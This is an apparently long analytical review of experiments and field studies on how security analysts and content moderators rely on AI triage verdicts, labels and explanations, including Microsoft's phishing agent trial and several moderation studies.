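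When people know neither the base rate nor their own accuracy, rarity can instead make them count more cases as threats. In experiments that Lyu and colleagues describe, people judged more neutral faces to be threatening once threatening faces became rare. A content moderator who sees fewer violent threats might start to treat milder insults as threats. This effect is less consistent than reluctance and seems to require a category with vague boundaries, so it is probably more likely with hate speech than with impossible travel alerts.

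### What ranking does to the base rate

Ranking divides a queue into parts with very different base rates. In the SOC with 3,000 daily alerts, attacks make up 1% of all alerts, but 2.25% (about one in 44) of the 1,200 that analysts open and only 0.17% (one in 600) of the 1,800 they leave unopened. An analyst who judges 100 alerts a day would see two or three attacks a day among the opened alerts, but only one every six working days among the unopened ones.

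Analysts sent to the low-ranked part should therefore catch a smaller share of the attacks there, even if they see no score or verdict. They only need to know which part they are working in, or to learn from experience that it contains almost no attacks. None of the experiments described here tested this with a ranked queue. Lyu and colleagues mention that triage gives urgent and non-urgent medical images different base rates, but they did not compare the two.

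The closest evidence comes from students classifying blood cells. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which one group knew that only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells. The students received no feedback during the main task, and on average they missed 51.1% of those cells. Combining up to seven students' answers by majority vote made the results slightly worse, because a majority vote amplifies errors that most voters make. A second opinion on a low-ranked alert may therefore add little if both reviewers expect it to be harmless. In a separate field experiment, Epping and colleagues reduced misses by changing the mix of planted test items.

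How much worse analysts would do in the low-ranked part depends on how performance changes with the base rate. Caruso and colleagues found that reluctance grew roughly in line with the gap in base rates, measured in percentage points. The two parts of the queue are only about two points apart, so that pattern predicts a small difference. But the rates differ by a factor of 13.5, so the logarithmic curve that Sawyer and Hancock report predicts a loss almost as large as the one between their 20% and 1% conditions. Few of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined used rates below 1%, so they don't show which pattern holds there.

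Requiring more evidence in the low-ranked part is partly reasonable. If an analyst finds a sign that is 20 times as common in attacks as in harmless alerts, the probability of an attack rises from 2.25% to about 32% in the opened part, but only from 0.17% to about 3% in the rest. However, if a missed attack costs $50,000 and a needless escalation costs $100, as assumed earlier, escalating is worthwhile above about 0.2%. An analyst who finds this sign in a low-ranked alert would therefore be wrong to dismiss it on the grounds that such alerts are nearly always harmless, even though they are.

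A SOC can't measure the effect just by comparing catch rates in the two parts. Attacks may rank low because they leave little recognisable evidence, which would also make them harder for people to spot. A fair test would hide the scores and verdicts and give two groups of analysts the same alerts, mixed into a batch with many attacks for one group and a batch with very few for the other.

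## How security analysts respond to a machine's verdict

A triage agent gives an analyst a verdict, usually with a written reason. To test how analysts respond to wrong verdicts, an experimenter has to plant them among right ones and compare the results with those of analysts who see no verdicts. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) did this with an agent that checks reported emails. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

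### Microsoft's phishing trial

Companies ask employees to report suspicious emails, and most of the reported emails turn out to be harmless. Microsoft's agent classifies each reported email as malicious or not malicious and adds a short explanation. Bono recruited 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft and gave each 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. For every email, the analyst could open a folder with a screenshot, the raw text, a list of links, pictures of the pages behind the links, and cleaned attachments. The analyst then answered "malicious" or "not malicious" and could not go back.

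The 52 analysts in the control group got their emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. The 56 in the "Aware" group saw the agent's verdict on each email and could read its explanation. Their queue began with the emails the agent had labeled malicious. The 59 in the "Blind" group got their emails in the same order as the Aware group, but saw no verdicts and no hint that AI had sorted the queue.

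Bono drew the queues from 93 emails, 11 of them malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to make the wrong verdicts by hand. To create a false "not malicious" verdict, Bono took a real phishing email, reversed the agent's verdict, and attached an explanation the agent had written for a similar harmless email. For example, a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Bono made false "malicious" verdicts in the same way and checked that no explanation obviously contradicted its email.

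In each queue, the agent appeared to flag five emails and dismiss 20, with one mistake in each group. Its precision and recall were both 80%, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's own measurements on large samples.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analyst's answer | Aware | Control | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, correctly flagged | "Malicious" | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Harmless, correctly dismissed | "Not malicious" | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
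| Harmless, wrongly flagged | "Malicious" | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Phishing, wrongly dismissed | "Not malicious" | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

Among analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict, 46% (about 26 of 56) missed the attack, compared with 17% (about 9 of 52) of those who saw no verdict. Each analyst saw only one such email. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 percentage points. When the agent's "not malicious" verdict was correct, it reduced false alarms from 35% to 14%.

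False "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect. Aware analysts accepted them 54% of the time, and the control group called the same kind of email malicious 48% of the time without prompting. Aware analysts also spent 53% longer on phishing emails than the control group. Bono concludes that they were not "rubber-stamping" the agent's malicious verdicts.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence on missed attacks. With so few people, the six-point gap is compatible with anything from about 13 points fewer errors to 25 points more. The emails that Bono chose for the false "malicious" verdicts also seem to have looked more suspicious than most, since the control group called only 35% of the other harmless emails malicious. The trial therefore shows that verdicts can cause omission errors, but not how many commission errors they cause. Liu and Gao found a similar asymmetry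 in language models that audited code, where false assurances did more harm than false alarms.

The order of the queue may also explain some of the missed attacks. An Aware analyst saw the wrongly dismissed phishing email as the only attack among 20 emails, while a control analyst saw it in a queue where one email in five was an attack. People can become more reluctant to report attacks when attacks are rare, even if they see no verdict. The Blind group had the same order as the Aware group, so its miss rate on these emails would show how much the order mattered, but Bono does not report that rate.

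The trial also can't separate the effect of the verdict from that of the explanation, because the Aware group got both. The explanation may well have mattered. *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), which draws on a survey of 248 SOC professionals and 24 interviews, finds that security staff were willing to accept explained outputs even when accuracy was lower. Such self-reports are weaker evidence than observed behavior, but a fluent explanation taken from a harmless email is a good test of the same tendency.

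### Where the 6.5-fold gain comes from

Bono's main result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute as analysts without it. This compares control analysts working through the whole queue with Aware analysts reviewing only the flagged emails. Aware analysts reviewed all 25 emails in the trial, so Bono calculated the result for the shorter queue from their answers and times on the flagged ones. Bono used the shorter queue because Microsoft's product closes the emails the agent judges harmless, so analysts never see them.

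About 83% of the gain came from hiding the dismissed emails, and the other 17% from the verdicts and explanations. Bono estimated the split by applying the same calculation to the Blind group, whose members would also have benefited from a shorter queue but had no verdicts to read.

Hiding the non-malicious emails almost automatically produces a large gain. About 12% of the reported emails were malicious, so a list of only those contains more than eight times as many attacks per email as the full queue. The gain per minute was a little smaller, partly because analysts spent longer on each phishing email than on a typical email in the full queue.

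The gain of 6.5 also holds only if the agent makes no mistakes, as it made none on the original 93 emails. If its precision and recall are 80%, the gain falls to 5.0. If, in addition, 20% of the emails are malicious, the gain falls to 3.1, which is still a large improvement.

Bono's accuracy figure, a 77% improvement in F1 score, depends on the same assumption. An analyst who sees only flagged emails can raise a false alarm only by confirming one of the agent's. If the agent raises none, precision is 100% whatever the analyst does. The improvement is 48% with an agent that is right 80% of the time. Both figures measure the agent and the analyst together, so they don't show that analysts became better at recognising phishing.

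### Whether people should see the dismissed emails

Bono concludes that there is little benefit in showing analysts the emails the agent has dismissed, because they tend to agree with the agent anyway. But they did catch 54% of the attacks it had wrongly dismissed. If the agent's recall is 80%, the share of phishing emails that the agent and the analyst find together is

dismissed emails hidden: 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.70

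dismissed emails shown with verdicts: 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.81

Hiding the dismissed emails makes the team miss about 11 more of every 100 phishing emails, so it finds a smaller share than the control group, which found 79%.

Bono reports recall of 0.70 and 0.79 but finds no loss of protection, because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.497). Adjusting for analysts' experience reduced the difference to four points. The adjustment matters because the Aware group had fewer of the least experienced analysts, whose recall was eight or nine points higher than the others', probably because they handle reported phishing every day. But Bono had set out to ask whether recall would stay within a narrow margin of manual work, such as three points either way. A four-point drop falls outside that margin, and the result is too uncertain to rule out a larger one.

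Finding those extra attacks takes a lot of time. The Aware group seems to have spent 2.8 minutes on each malicious email and 1.8 on each harmless one. The paper gives these times in seconds, which is too short for anyone to open a folder and read it. Five emails at 2.8 minutes and 20 at 1.8 add up to 50 minutes, close to the 50.5 the paper gives for the full set. The control group's times add up to 57.5 minutes, close to the stated 56.9.

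On that reading, an Aware analyst spent about 36 minutes on the 20 dismissed emails and found 0.54 phishing emails on average, or one every 67 minutes. Among the flagged emails, the same analyst found one every four minutes. In Microsoft's actual mail, about 12% of reported emails are malicious. If an agent with 80% precision and recall screened them, roughly one in 37 of the emails it dismissed would be an attack. An analyst would then need about two hours to find one, and would raise nine false alarms in that time.

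A team could also show analysts the dismissed emails without the verdicts. If analysts then performed like the control group, they would catch 83% of the attacks the agent missed.

| Treatment of the 20 dismissed emails | Phishing found, whole queue | Extra minutes | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Shown with verdicts | 81% | 36 | 2.7 |
| Shown without verdicts | 87% | 48 | 6.7 |

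The last row is probably optimistic, because the control analysts reviewed an ordinary mix of emails. Analysts who know that an agent has already dismissed every email they are reviewing may look less carefully.

Whether 36 minutes is too much for half a phishing email depends on the cost of a missed attack, as in the formula for the closing threshold, and on what else the analyst could do with the time. At $60 an hour, two hours of review cost $120, which is cheap if a missed phishing email costs thousands. A SOC with hundreds of unopened alerts may still have better uses for those two hours. Hiding the dismissed emails can therefore make sense for an overloaded team, but the justification is the shortage of time rather than Bono's suggestion that people add almost nothing.

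The case for hiding the emails the agent dismisses gets stronger as the agent improves. If the agent's recall were 95%, the team would find 84% of phishing emails with the dismissed ones hidden and 86% with them shown. To estimate its agent's recall, a team needs to audit a sample of the dismissed emails.

### How much of the 46% was over-reliance

Some of the analysts who accepted a false "not malicious" verdict had good reason to. Bono told the Aware group that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, and in their queues 19 of the 20 were. Before opening an email the agent had dismissed, an analyst should therefore have assumed a 1 in 20 chance that it was an attack.

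The scoring rule gave four points for correctly identifying a phishing email and one for correctly identifying a harmless one. If q is the probability of an attack, answering "malicious" earns 4q points on average and answering "not malicious" earns 1 − q. "Malicious" is the better answer when q is above 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. To get there from odds of 1 to 19, the analyst needs evidence of strength

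(1 ÷ 4) ÷ (1 ÷ 19) = 4.75

The email has to contain evidence at least 4.75 times as likely to appear in an attack as in a harmless email.

The control group's judgement was not that reliable. Without verdicts, analysts called 83% of these phishing emails malicious, but also 35% of the correctly dismissed harmless ones. They were therefore only about 2.4 times as likely to call an email malicious when it was an attack as when it was harmless. An Aware analyst with the same skill who thought a dismissed email looked malicious would have had about an 11% chance of being right, so "not malicious" was still the better answer under the trial's scoring.

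The average scores, out of 40 points, confirm this. They follow from the rates in Bono's results and the makeup of each queue.

| Strategy | Five flagged emails | 20 dismissed emails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every verdict | 16.0 | 19.0 | 35.0 |
| Aware group | 14.5 | 18.5 | 33.0 |
| Control group | 13.6 | 15.7 | 29.3 |

Analysts with the agent did better than analysts alone but worse than the agent alone, which is the usual result with a reliable aid. Someone who accepted all 25 verdicts without reading the emails would have scored two points more than the average Aware analyst and finished much sooner. Speed also counted towards pay, because Bono ranked analysts by the product of their speed and accuracy percentiles. The top tenth received $85, and most of the others who finished in good faith received $35.

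Under the bell-curve model of signal detection, an analyst who could tell attacks from harmless emails as well as the control group, and who required evidence of 4.75 before answering "malicious", would have missed about 69% of the attacks the agent wrongly dismissed. By that standard, the Aware group as a whole relied on the agent too little, but some individuals may have relied on it too much. An analyst who accepted a "not malicious" verdict without opening the folder, or who saw a link to an obviously fake login page and dismissed the email anyway, ignored evidence much stronger than the average. The published averages can't show how many analysts did that.

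A SOC has much more to lose from a missed attack than the scoring rule implied. Bono chose a ratio of four to one to reflect the higher cost of missing an attack, but the ratio is 500 to 1 with the costs used earlier, $50,000 for a missed attack and $100 for a needless escalation. At that ratio, an analyst should escalate a dismissed email unless the evidence is at least 26 times as likely to come from a harmless email as from an attack. Even at a cost ratio of 19 to 1, evidence that points neither way would justify escalating. Missing 46% of the agent's errors would then be serious over-reliance, although it was reasonable in the trial. Nobody knows whether the same analysts would have been more careful with more at stake.

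The agent's natural mistakes may also be harder to catch than the planted ones. The agent had correctly classified all of the phishing emails that Bono relabelled, and so had most of the control group. A phishing email that the agent misclassifies on its own is likely to be a better imitation, and the agent's explanation would fit it exactly instead of coming from another email. Analysts would probably miss more of those attacks with or without a verdict, so the trial's 29-point difference may not apply to natural mistakes.

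Analysts in a SOC are rarely told how often the agent is right, so they have to judge its accuracy from experience. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, had participants triage simulated alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. Some participants accepted more and more of its recommendations and spent less time on each. Others, who had met a misleading recommendation early on, kept checking and overriding the tool even after it had improved. Participants also accepted recommendations more readily when they were worded assertively.

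The study only weakly supports the idea that first impressions last. Malamas and Koutras give no sample size or effect sizes. They also write that all participants saw the same alerts in the same order with the same tool behaviour, so it is unclear how only some of them could have seen an early error.

### What analysts kept in a working SOC

Bono's analysts used the agent for about an hour. Banstola and colleagues followed analysts for months as they used an agent on real alerts at a university SOC, the one where the agent misread a background link about malware. Two of the researchers had joined the SOC as analysts and built the agent around its routines. They then compared the agent's drafts with the reports other analysts filed on 108 tickets, mostly from May to July 2026. The data cover six analysts, two of whom handled 81 of the tickets.

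Analysts used some or all of the agent's text in 98 of the 108 reports (91%), including 35 that they filed with the text unchanged. They kept the agent's verdict in 72 reports (67%) and its recommended action in 74 (69%). In the other 34, they removed the recommended action without replacing it, but usually kept most of the investigation that had led to it.

How often they kept a verdict depended heavily on what it was.

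| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Kept by the analyst | Changed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | none |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | benign 26, malicious 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | benign 7, uncertain 1 |

Analysts accepted every benign verdict and changed about a quarter of the malicious ones. Of their 36 changes, 34 made the verdict less serious. Similarly, analysts in the Microsoft trial questioned "malicious" verdicts and tended to accept "not malicious" ones.

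The field study can't show whether the 38 benign verdicts were right, because nobody independently established what had happened in each case. Banstola and colleagues point out that the analysts could not independently judge the agent's accuracy because they had read its reasoning. If 1% of such tickets involved a real attack, 38 tickets would contain 0.4 attacks on average. With a good agent, analysts would accept all 38 verdicts whether they checked them carefully or not at all.

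The verdicts conflicted outright on seven tickets, which the agent judged malicious and the analyst judged benign. Banstola and colleagues count one as a clear error by the agent and the other six as matters of judgement. In five of the six, the disagreement was about how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when a detection rule had matched an attack pattern. In four of those five, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, and the analysts saw no reason to do more.

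In 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the agent's statement that it was uncertain. This was sometimes reasonable, as with the students' Cloudflare tunnels, which the analysts recognised. But someone reading the filed report later sees only a firm verdict and can't tell whether the analyst settled the question or just removed the sentence.

Some evidence suggests that analysts did read the drafts. When their verdict conflicted with the agent's, the median similarity between the draft and the filed report was 68%, compared with 97% when the verdicts matched. Even a report written from scratch scores about 50%, because it names the same machines and addresses, so analysts who disagreed rewrote a lot. One analyst asked the agent where a suspicious web address had come from and learned that the agent had invented it. However, analysts sent the agent follow-up messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

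Banstola and colleagues find these observations reassuring about over-trust, but they caution that the agent was an unofficial tool that analysts used at their own risk, and that people may check less once management has approved it. The analysts also had at least six months' experience, and they chose which tickets to give the agent, so they could have avoided those it handled badly. One of the heaviest users, who estimated that the agent halved the time a ticket took, said near the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." An analyst who always works with the agent gets little practice at judging alerts unaided.

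### Correct verdicts with poor explanations

Asking analysts to justify their verdicts in writing would help a manager detect over-reliance only if analysts who had examined an alert properly could usually explain their decision. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested this with 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking part of Europe. The analysts were not allowed to use AI.

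Each analyst had 30 minutes for six cases from the SOC's own records, with the usual tools and data. Two cases were real threats and four were false alarms. The analysts had to classify each case and explain their reasoning as specifically as they could. Three reviewers then judged whether each explanation showed an understanding of the cause or would help another analyst. The reviewers did not accept explanations that only said "this is suspicious" or repeated the alert's name.

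According to the paper's summary, 60 of the 72 classifications were correct (83%), but only 22 (31%) were both correct and properly explained. The paper's results for each case, shown here, put that last count at 23, not 22.

| Case | Correct, of 12 | Correct and well explained |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan (false alarm) | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' network traffic (false alarm) | 11 | 1 |
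| Contact with an attacker's server (threat) | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check (false alarm) | 9 | 2 |
| Wi-Fi retransmission (false alarm) | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious PowerShell script (threat) | 10 | 4 |

Calling all six cases false alarms would have scored 67%, so the analysts' 83% is less impressive than it looks. On the two real threats, they gave the right answer 19 times out of 24. The paper classifies the Windows connectivity check as a false alarm, but a footnote describes it as a true one. If the footnote is right, the share of correct classifications falls to 75%.

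Analysts did best on the vulnerability scan, where the SOC's asset database listed the source of the traffic as the company's own scanner, which settled the question. The developers' traffic had no such obvious marker, and some analysts said it felt normal. Moosmann and colleagues suggest that analysts often decide by intuition or experience, or can't put their reasoning into words. Analysts also had little time to write, with thirty minutes for six cases.

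Some of the poor explanations relied on another machine's verdict. For the PowerShell script, several analysts wrote that the security software had recognised the file as malicious. This was true, but equally true of every alert from that software. One analyst dismissed a case, commenting that the software had prevented the action, so everything was fine. Analysts can therefore rely on a tool's verdict even when no AI agent is involved.

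An analyst's written explanation is weak evidence of whether the analyst deferred to an agent. Most explanations were poor even without an agent, and in the university SOC a thorough report could be the agent's text with the analyst's name on it. Time spent and confidence may be no better. The fastest of the 12 analysts finished in 18 minutes, was very confident, and was among the three worst performers, but the other 11 all used the full half hour, and their results varied widely. The three best performers checked several log fields and compared them with the asset database, which suggests that a record of what an analyst opened would be more informative than what the analyst wrote.

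### The Cloud Security Alliance's benchmark

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a larger comparison, reports that analysts with an AI agent were 22–29% more accurate and 45–61% faster than those without one. The alliance, an industry association, had 148 people with varying experience in SOC work or incident response investigate two alerts, one about access to a cloud storage bucket and the other about a series of failed logins. It randomly assigned them to use either an agent made by Dropzone AI or standard tools from Amazon and Microsoft.

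The published accounts disagree about the accuracy gain. Accuracy here means correctly deciding whether the alert needed further action.

| Account | Storage alert, with AI and without | Login alert, with AI and without |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance's blog | 97% and 68% | 85% and 63% |
| Virtualization Review | 97% and 86% | 85% and 81% |

The scores in the first row, from the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), differ by 29 percentage points for the first alert and 22 for the second. The headline presents these differences as percentages, which understates the improvement these scores imply. In relative terms, analysts with the agent were 43% and 35% more accurate. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release (2025) also swaps the two gains, giving 22% for the first alert and 29% for the second.

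A bigger problem is that Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* puts the manual group's scores at 86% and 81%, which leaves gains of only 11 and 4 points. Dropzone AI's figures match the alliance's blog, so the alliance more likely intended the larger gain. But outsiders can't treat either gain as settled while published accounts of the study differ so much on the control group's results.

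Dropzone AI had a clear interest in the study's outcome. Its post *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* says the company commissioned the study, while another of its posts calls the study independent. The Cloud Security Alliance says that its own researchers analysed the data and that Dropzone AI, a corporate member that supported the project, had no influence on the content. Even if the study is sound, the sponsor's choice of question matters here.

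As far as the published accounts show, the study did not test wrong verdicts. Virtualization Review quotes the report as saying that it focused on alerts "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding". Neither the alliance nor Dropzone AI describes a case in which the agent was wrong. The study can therefore show that people do better with correct verdicts, but not how often they would follow wrong ones. If Bono had used only correct verdicts, the Aware group would have looked better than the control group on every kind of email, and the 46% figure would not have appeared.

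Participants' confidence evidently did not follow their accuracy. Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, although by the alliance's own scores one group was right about two thirds of the time and the other about nine times in ten. Virtualization Review treats the ratings as evidence against over-reliance because the agent did not inflate them, but confidence that does not follow accuracy would be unlikely to warn anyone that they had accepted a wrong verdict.

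The Cloud Security Alliance also used the length and completeness of written reports to measure how thoroughly people investigated. From the first alert to the second, completeness fell by 29% in the manual group and 16% in the agent group, which the alliance attributes to fatigue. The two alerts were different, so the second may have been harder to document fully. Descriptions of the investigation steps also became 27% shorter in the manual group and 7% longer in the agent group. The alliance takes longer notes as a sign of more careful work, but that is doubtful when people can paste an agent's text. Analysts in the university SOC filed a third of their reports with the agent's wording unchanged.

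## How content reviewers respond to a model's label

It is harder to say when a moderator is wrong to agree with a model's label than when a security analyst is, because whether a post counts as hate speech depends on the platform's written policy, who is speaking to whom, and how moderators interpret both. Either an intruder or the account's owner made the Moscow login, regardless of what the analyst decides.

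### What counts as a wrong label

Reviewers disagree about posts even when they see no label. The research survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of mostly implicit insults on which human raters agreed only moderately about harm and intent. It also cites evidence that the number of messages people call harmful varies with their personality.

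Researchers often handle this by treating the majority's view as correct. Suppose 60 of 100 moderators would call a post hateful if they judged it unaided. By the majority standard, the other 40 are already wrong. If a model labels the post "not hateful" and 50 moderators then agree with it, the label has added only ten wrong answers, and counting all 50 as over-reliance would overstate its effect fivefold. The same shift of ten would be much more worrying on a post that 98 of 100 moderators would call hateful, because here the ten have joined a large minority.

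Platforms judge moderators' decisions by policy rather than by majority vote. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, note that trained moderators apply a specific set of community standards, typically to comments that someone has reported. Their own participants were untrained and saw comments without the surrounding conversation. A detailed policy can settle cases that divide ordinary users, so moderators may disagree less than people in experiments do.

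Agreement among reviewers is also weak evidence of accuracy if they all saw the same label. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bias in the Loop* that such agreement can make AI-assisted labelling look better than it is. The reference answers therefore need to come from people who did not see the label.

The time available for each item also matters. Carton's participants spent 10 to 12 seconds on each comment. Meta's reviewers averaged about 133 items a day in 2021, which allows about three and a half minutes each in an eight-hour day, but long videos could take up much of that time. Someone with ten seconds can read a short comment but not the thread around it, so accepting a label that is usually right may be the best choice available.

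### Highlighted words

Carton and colleagues tested whether people could spot a toxicity model's errors if they saw which words had led to its prediction. They recruited 480 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and showed each of them 48 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Participants predicted what share of people would call each comment toxic: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. Another 54 people had already rated each comment, and the correct answer reflected how much those raters disagreed.

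The model was right on 86% of ordinary comments in its dataset but only 37.5% of the comments in the experiment, because Carton and colleagues deliberately chose many of its errors. They told participants that the model was "not entirely reliable".

| What participants saw | Right | Agreed with model | Too mild | Too harsh | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
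| Highlighted words | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Model's prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlighted words | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Participants agreed with the model 53.5% of the time when they saw its prediction and 43% of the time when they didn't, so showing the prediction accounted for only about ten points of the agreement. When they saw the prediction, participants were more accurate on comments the model got right and less accurate on those it got wrong. Overall accuracy fell by about two points, which could be due to chance. Because there were four possible answers, some people who switched to the model's wrong answer would have been wrong anyway.

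Adding highlights to the prediction did not significantly change accuracy or agreement, but it cut the average time back to about ten seconds. Highlights without a prediction made people more likely to underestimate how toxic a comment was, perhaps because they paid less attention to the rest of the text. The model highlighted little or nothing in comments it classified as harmless, and participants were less inclined to question missing highlights than visible ones. Similarly, security analysts challenged "malicious" verdicts more often than benign ones.

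Highlights can also make an error look better supported. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined a toxicity model's false alarms and found that the highlights sometimes marked a single swear word or political term that was harmless in context. That word may have caused the error, but a moderator in a hurry could take the red marking as evidence for the label.

### Errors close to the right answer

Moderators often have to decide which rule a post breaks as well as whether it breaks one. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to 450 ordinary users in Germany. The participants reported illegal posts on an imitation social network and chose the provision of German criminal law that each post violated.

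One group of 150 people saw a single provision that an AI suggested, with a short reason. Another 150 saw arguments for and against several provisions, and the rest had no AI help. Each person in the two AI groups reported two illegal posts, and the AI was wrong about one of them.

| Form of AI help | Right when AI was right | Right when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
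| Arguments for and against several provisions | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The AI favoured the same wrong provision in both groups, so the 28-point gap in the last column comes from how it presented its answer. Some of the 54% who were wrong after a single bad suggestion would have chosen wrongly without help, so not all of them over-relied on it.

The most misleading errors were those closest to the right answer, such as suggesting the provision on incitement for a post that violated the one on hate speech. People were much better at rejecting a provision that had nothing to do with the post. A moderation model that sometimes makes absurd errors may therefore mislead reviewers less than one whose errors all look plausible.

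On these figures, a single suggestion produces more correct reports overall only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. That estimate is uncertain, because the single suggestion's advantage when the AI was right (4.7 points) was not statistically significant.

### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

Beck and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites. They had 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports, though the researchers had prepared these suggestions by hand. Each person checked ten tables, and only the last seven counted towards the results. Four of those seven suggestions were wrong, so accepting everything would have scored 43% and rejecting everything 57%.

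Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter corrections rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject suggestions without making them worse at judging them.

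This kind of reluctance could still do harm on a platform. If moderators can accept a "no violation" label with one click but have to choose a policy clause and write a reason to remove the post, they would tend to leave more harmful posts up. If removal were the one-click option, they would tend to take down more harmless posts.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey about AI and automation. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more of the wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who were favourable to AI. Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, but the pattern remained after they adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

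Sceptics also had an advantage because most of the scored suggestions were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of wrong suggestions and rejects 25% of correct ones, while a more trusting colleague catches 60% and rejects 15%. If four of the seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic is right 72% of the time and the colleague 71%. If only 5% of suggestions are wrong, the sceptic's accuracy is 75% and the colleague's is 84%. A platform with a good model could therefore lose accuracy by choosing sceptical moderators, though they would still catch more of the model's errors.

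A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect on accuracy. Making the first three suggestions all correct or all wrong also had no clear effect, which counts against the idea from Malamas and Koutras's security study that early errors leave a lasting impression.

People caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of mistyped or invented numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of suggestions that broke a written rule for what counted as a valid figure, even though the rules were on the screen. This last result is the most relevant to moderation, because a model can quote a post accurately and still misapply the policy. But the experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show whether the suggestions made people worse at applying the rules or the rules were just hard to apply.

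Like moderators, people checking emissions figures compare a suggestion with written definitions. But in the experiment, experts had established one correct answer for each table, no one's speech was at stake, and the task was short. Moderators also have training and experience with their policy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that extra work changes people's answers than of how many errors a moderator would miss.

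### A bare label or something to look for

A label shows a moderator the model's conclusion, but not what the moderator may have overlooked. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to supply that missing information and tested it in a preregistered study, with the analysis plan published beforehand. They asked 232 crowdworkers in the United States to read 28 conversations between a person and a chatbot and judge whether the final response was toxic. A judgment counted as correct if it matched the majority verdict of a large pool of raters.

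Participants always saw the verdict of one group within that pool, university-educated millennial Asian women. They judged seven conversations with no further help and seven with each of three kinds of AI help.

| Additional help | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0–53.9% |
| AI label, "toxic" or "not toxic" | 48.2% | 43.8–52.3% |
| General features of the text | 48.0% | 44.0–51.9% |
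| Signals chosen to add to the group's verdict | 60.9% | 56.7–65.1% |

Each signal in the last row contained the name of a pattern, such as "promotes violence" or "offers safe alternative", a short excerpt and a one-sentence explanation. Guo and colleagues had trained their model to report only patterns that improved on the group's verdict. Some participants benefited far more than others.

The bare label did not improve accuracy. Guo and colleagues don't report how often the label was wrong on the conversations that participants saw, or how participants did when it was wrong, so the study doesn't show whether people followed its errors. Accuracy near 50% is also puzzling, since the group's verdict matched the majority's on 84.7% of conversations in the full dataset. If the 28 conversations were typical, participants relied on that verdict too little, because they could have done far better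 by copying it. If the verdict was often wrong on those conversations, they may have relied on it too much.

The useful signals may also have worked partly as labels, since a note that a response "promotes violence" practically gives the answer. Guo and colleagues did not deliberately include false signals, so their study does not rule out that a misleading note could do as much harm as a wrong label, or more.

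The quality of an explanation matters. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) showed more than 450 crowdworkers short explanations of the prejudice that a post implied. On subtly toxic posts, explanations written by experts improved the crowdworkers' performance by 7.2%, compared with 2.4% for those written by the language model GPT-3.5. Current models may well write better explanations. Like Guo and colleagues' signals, and unlike highlighted words, these explanations described what a post might mean.

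### Disputes between a customer and a business

Some moderation decisions have no agreed right answer. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studied disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review site. Fifty ordinary users each read 70 disputes and chose which side to support on a five-point scale. Half of them also saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had written these using the verdicts and reasons of the site's volunteer moderators. The suggestions therefore have no known error rate, and the study measured which side people supported, not whether they were right.

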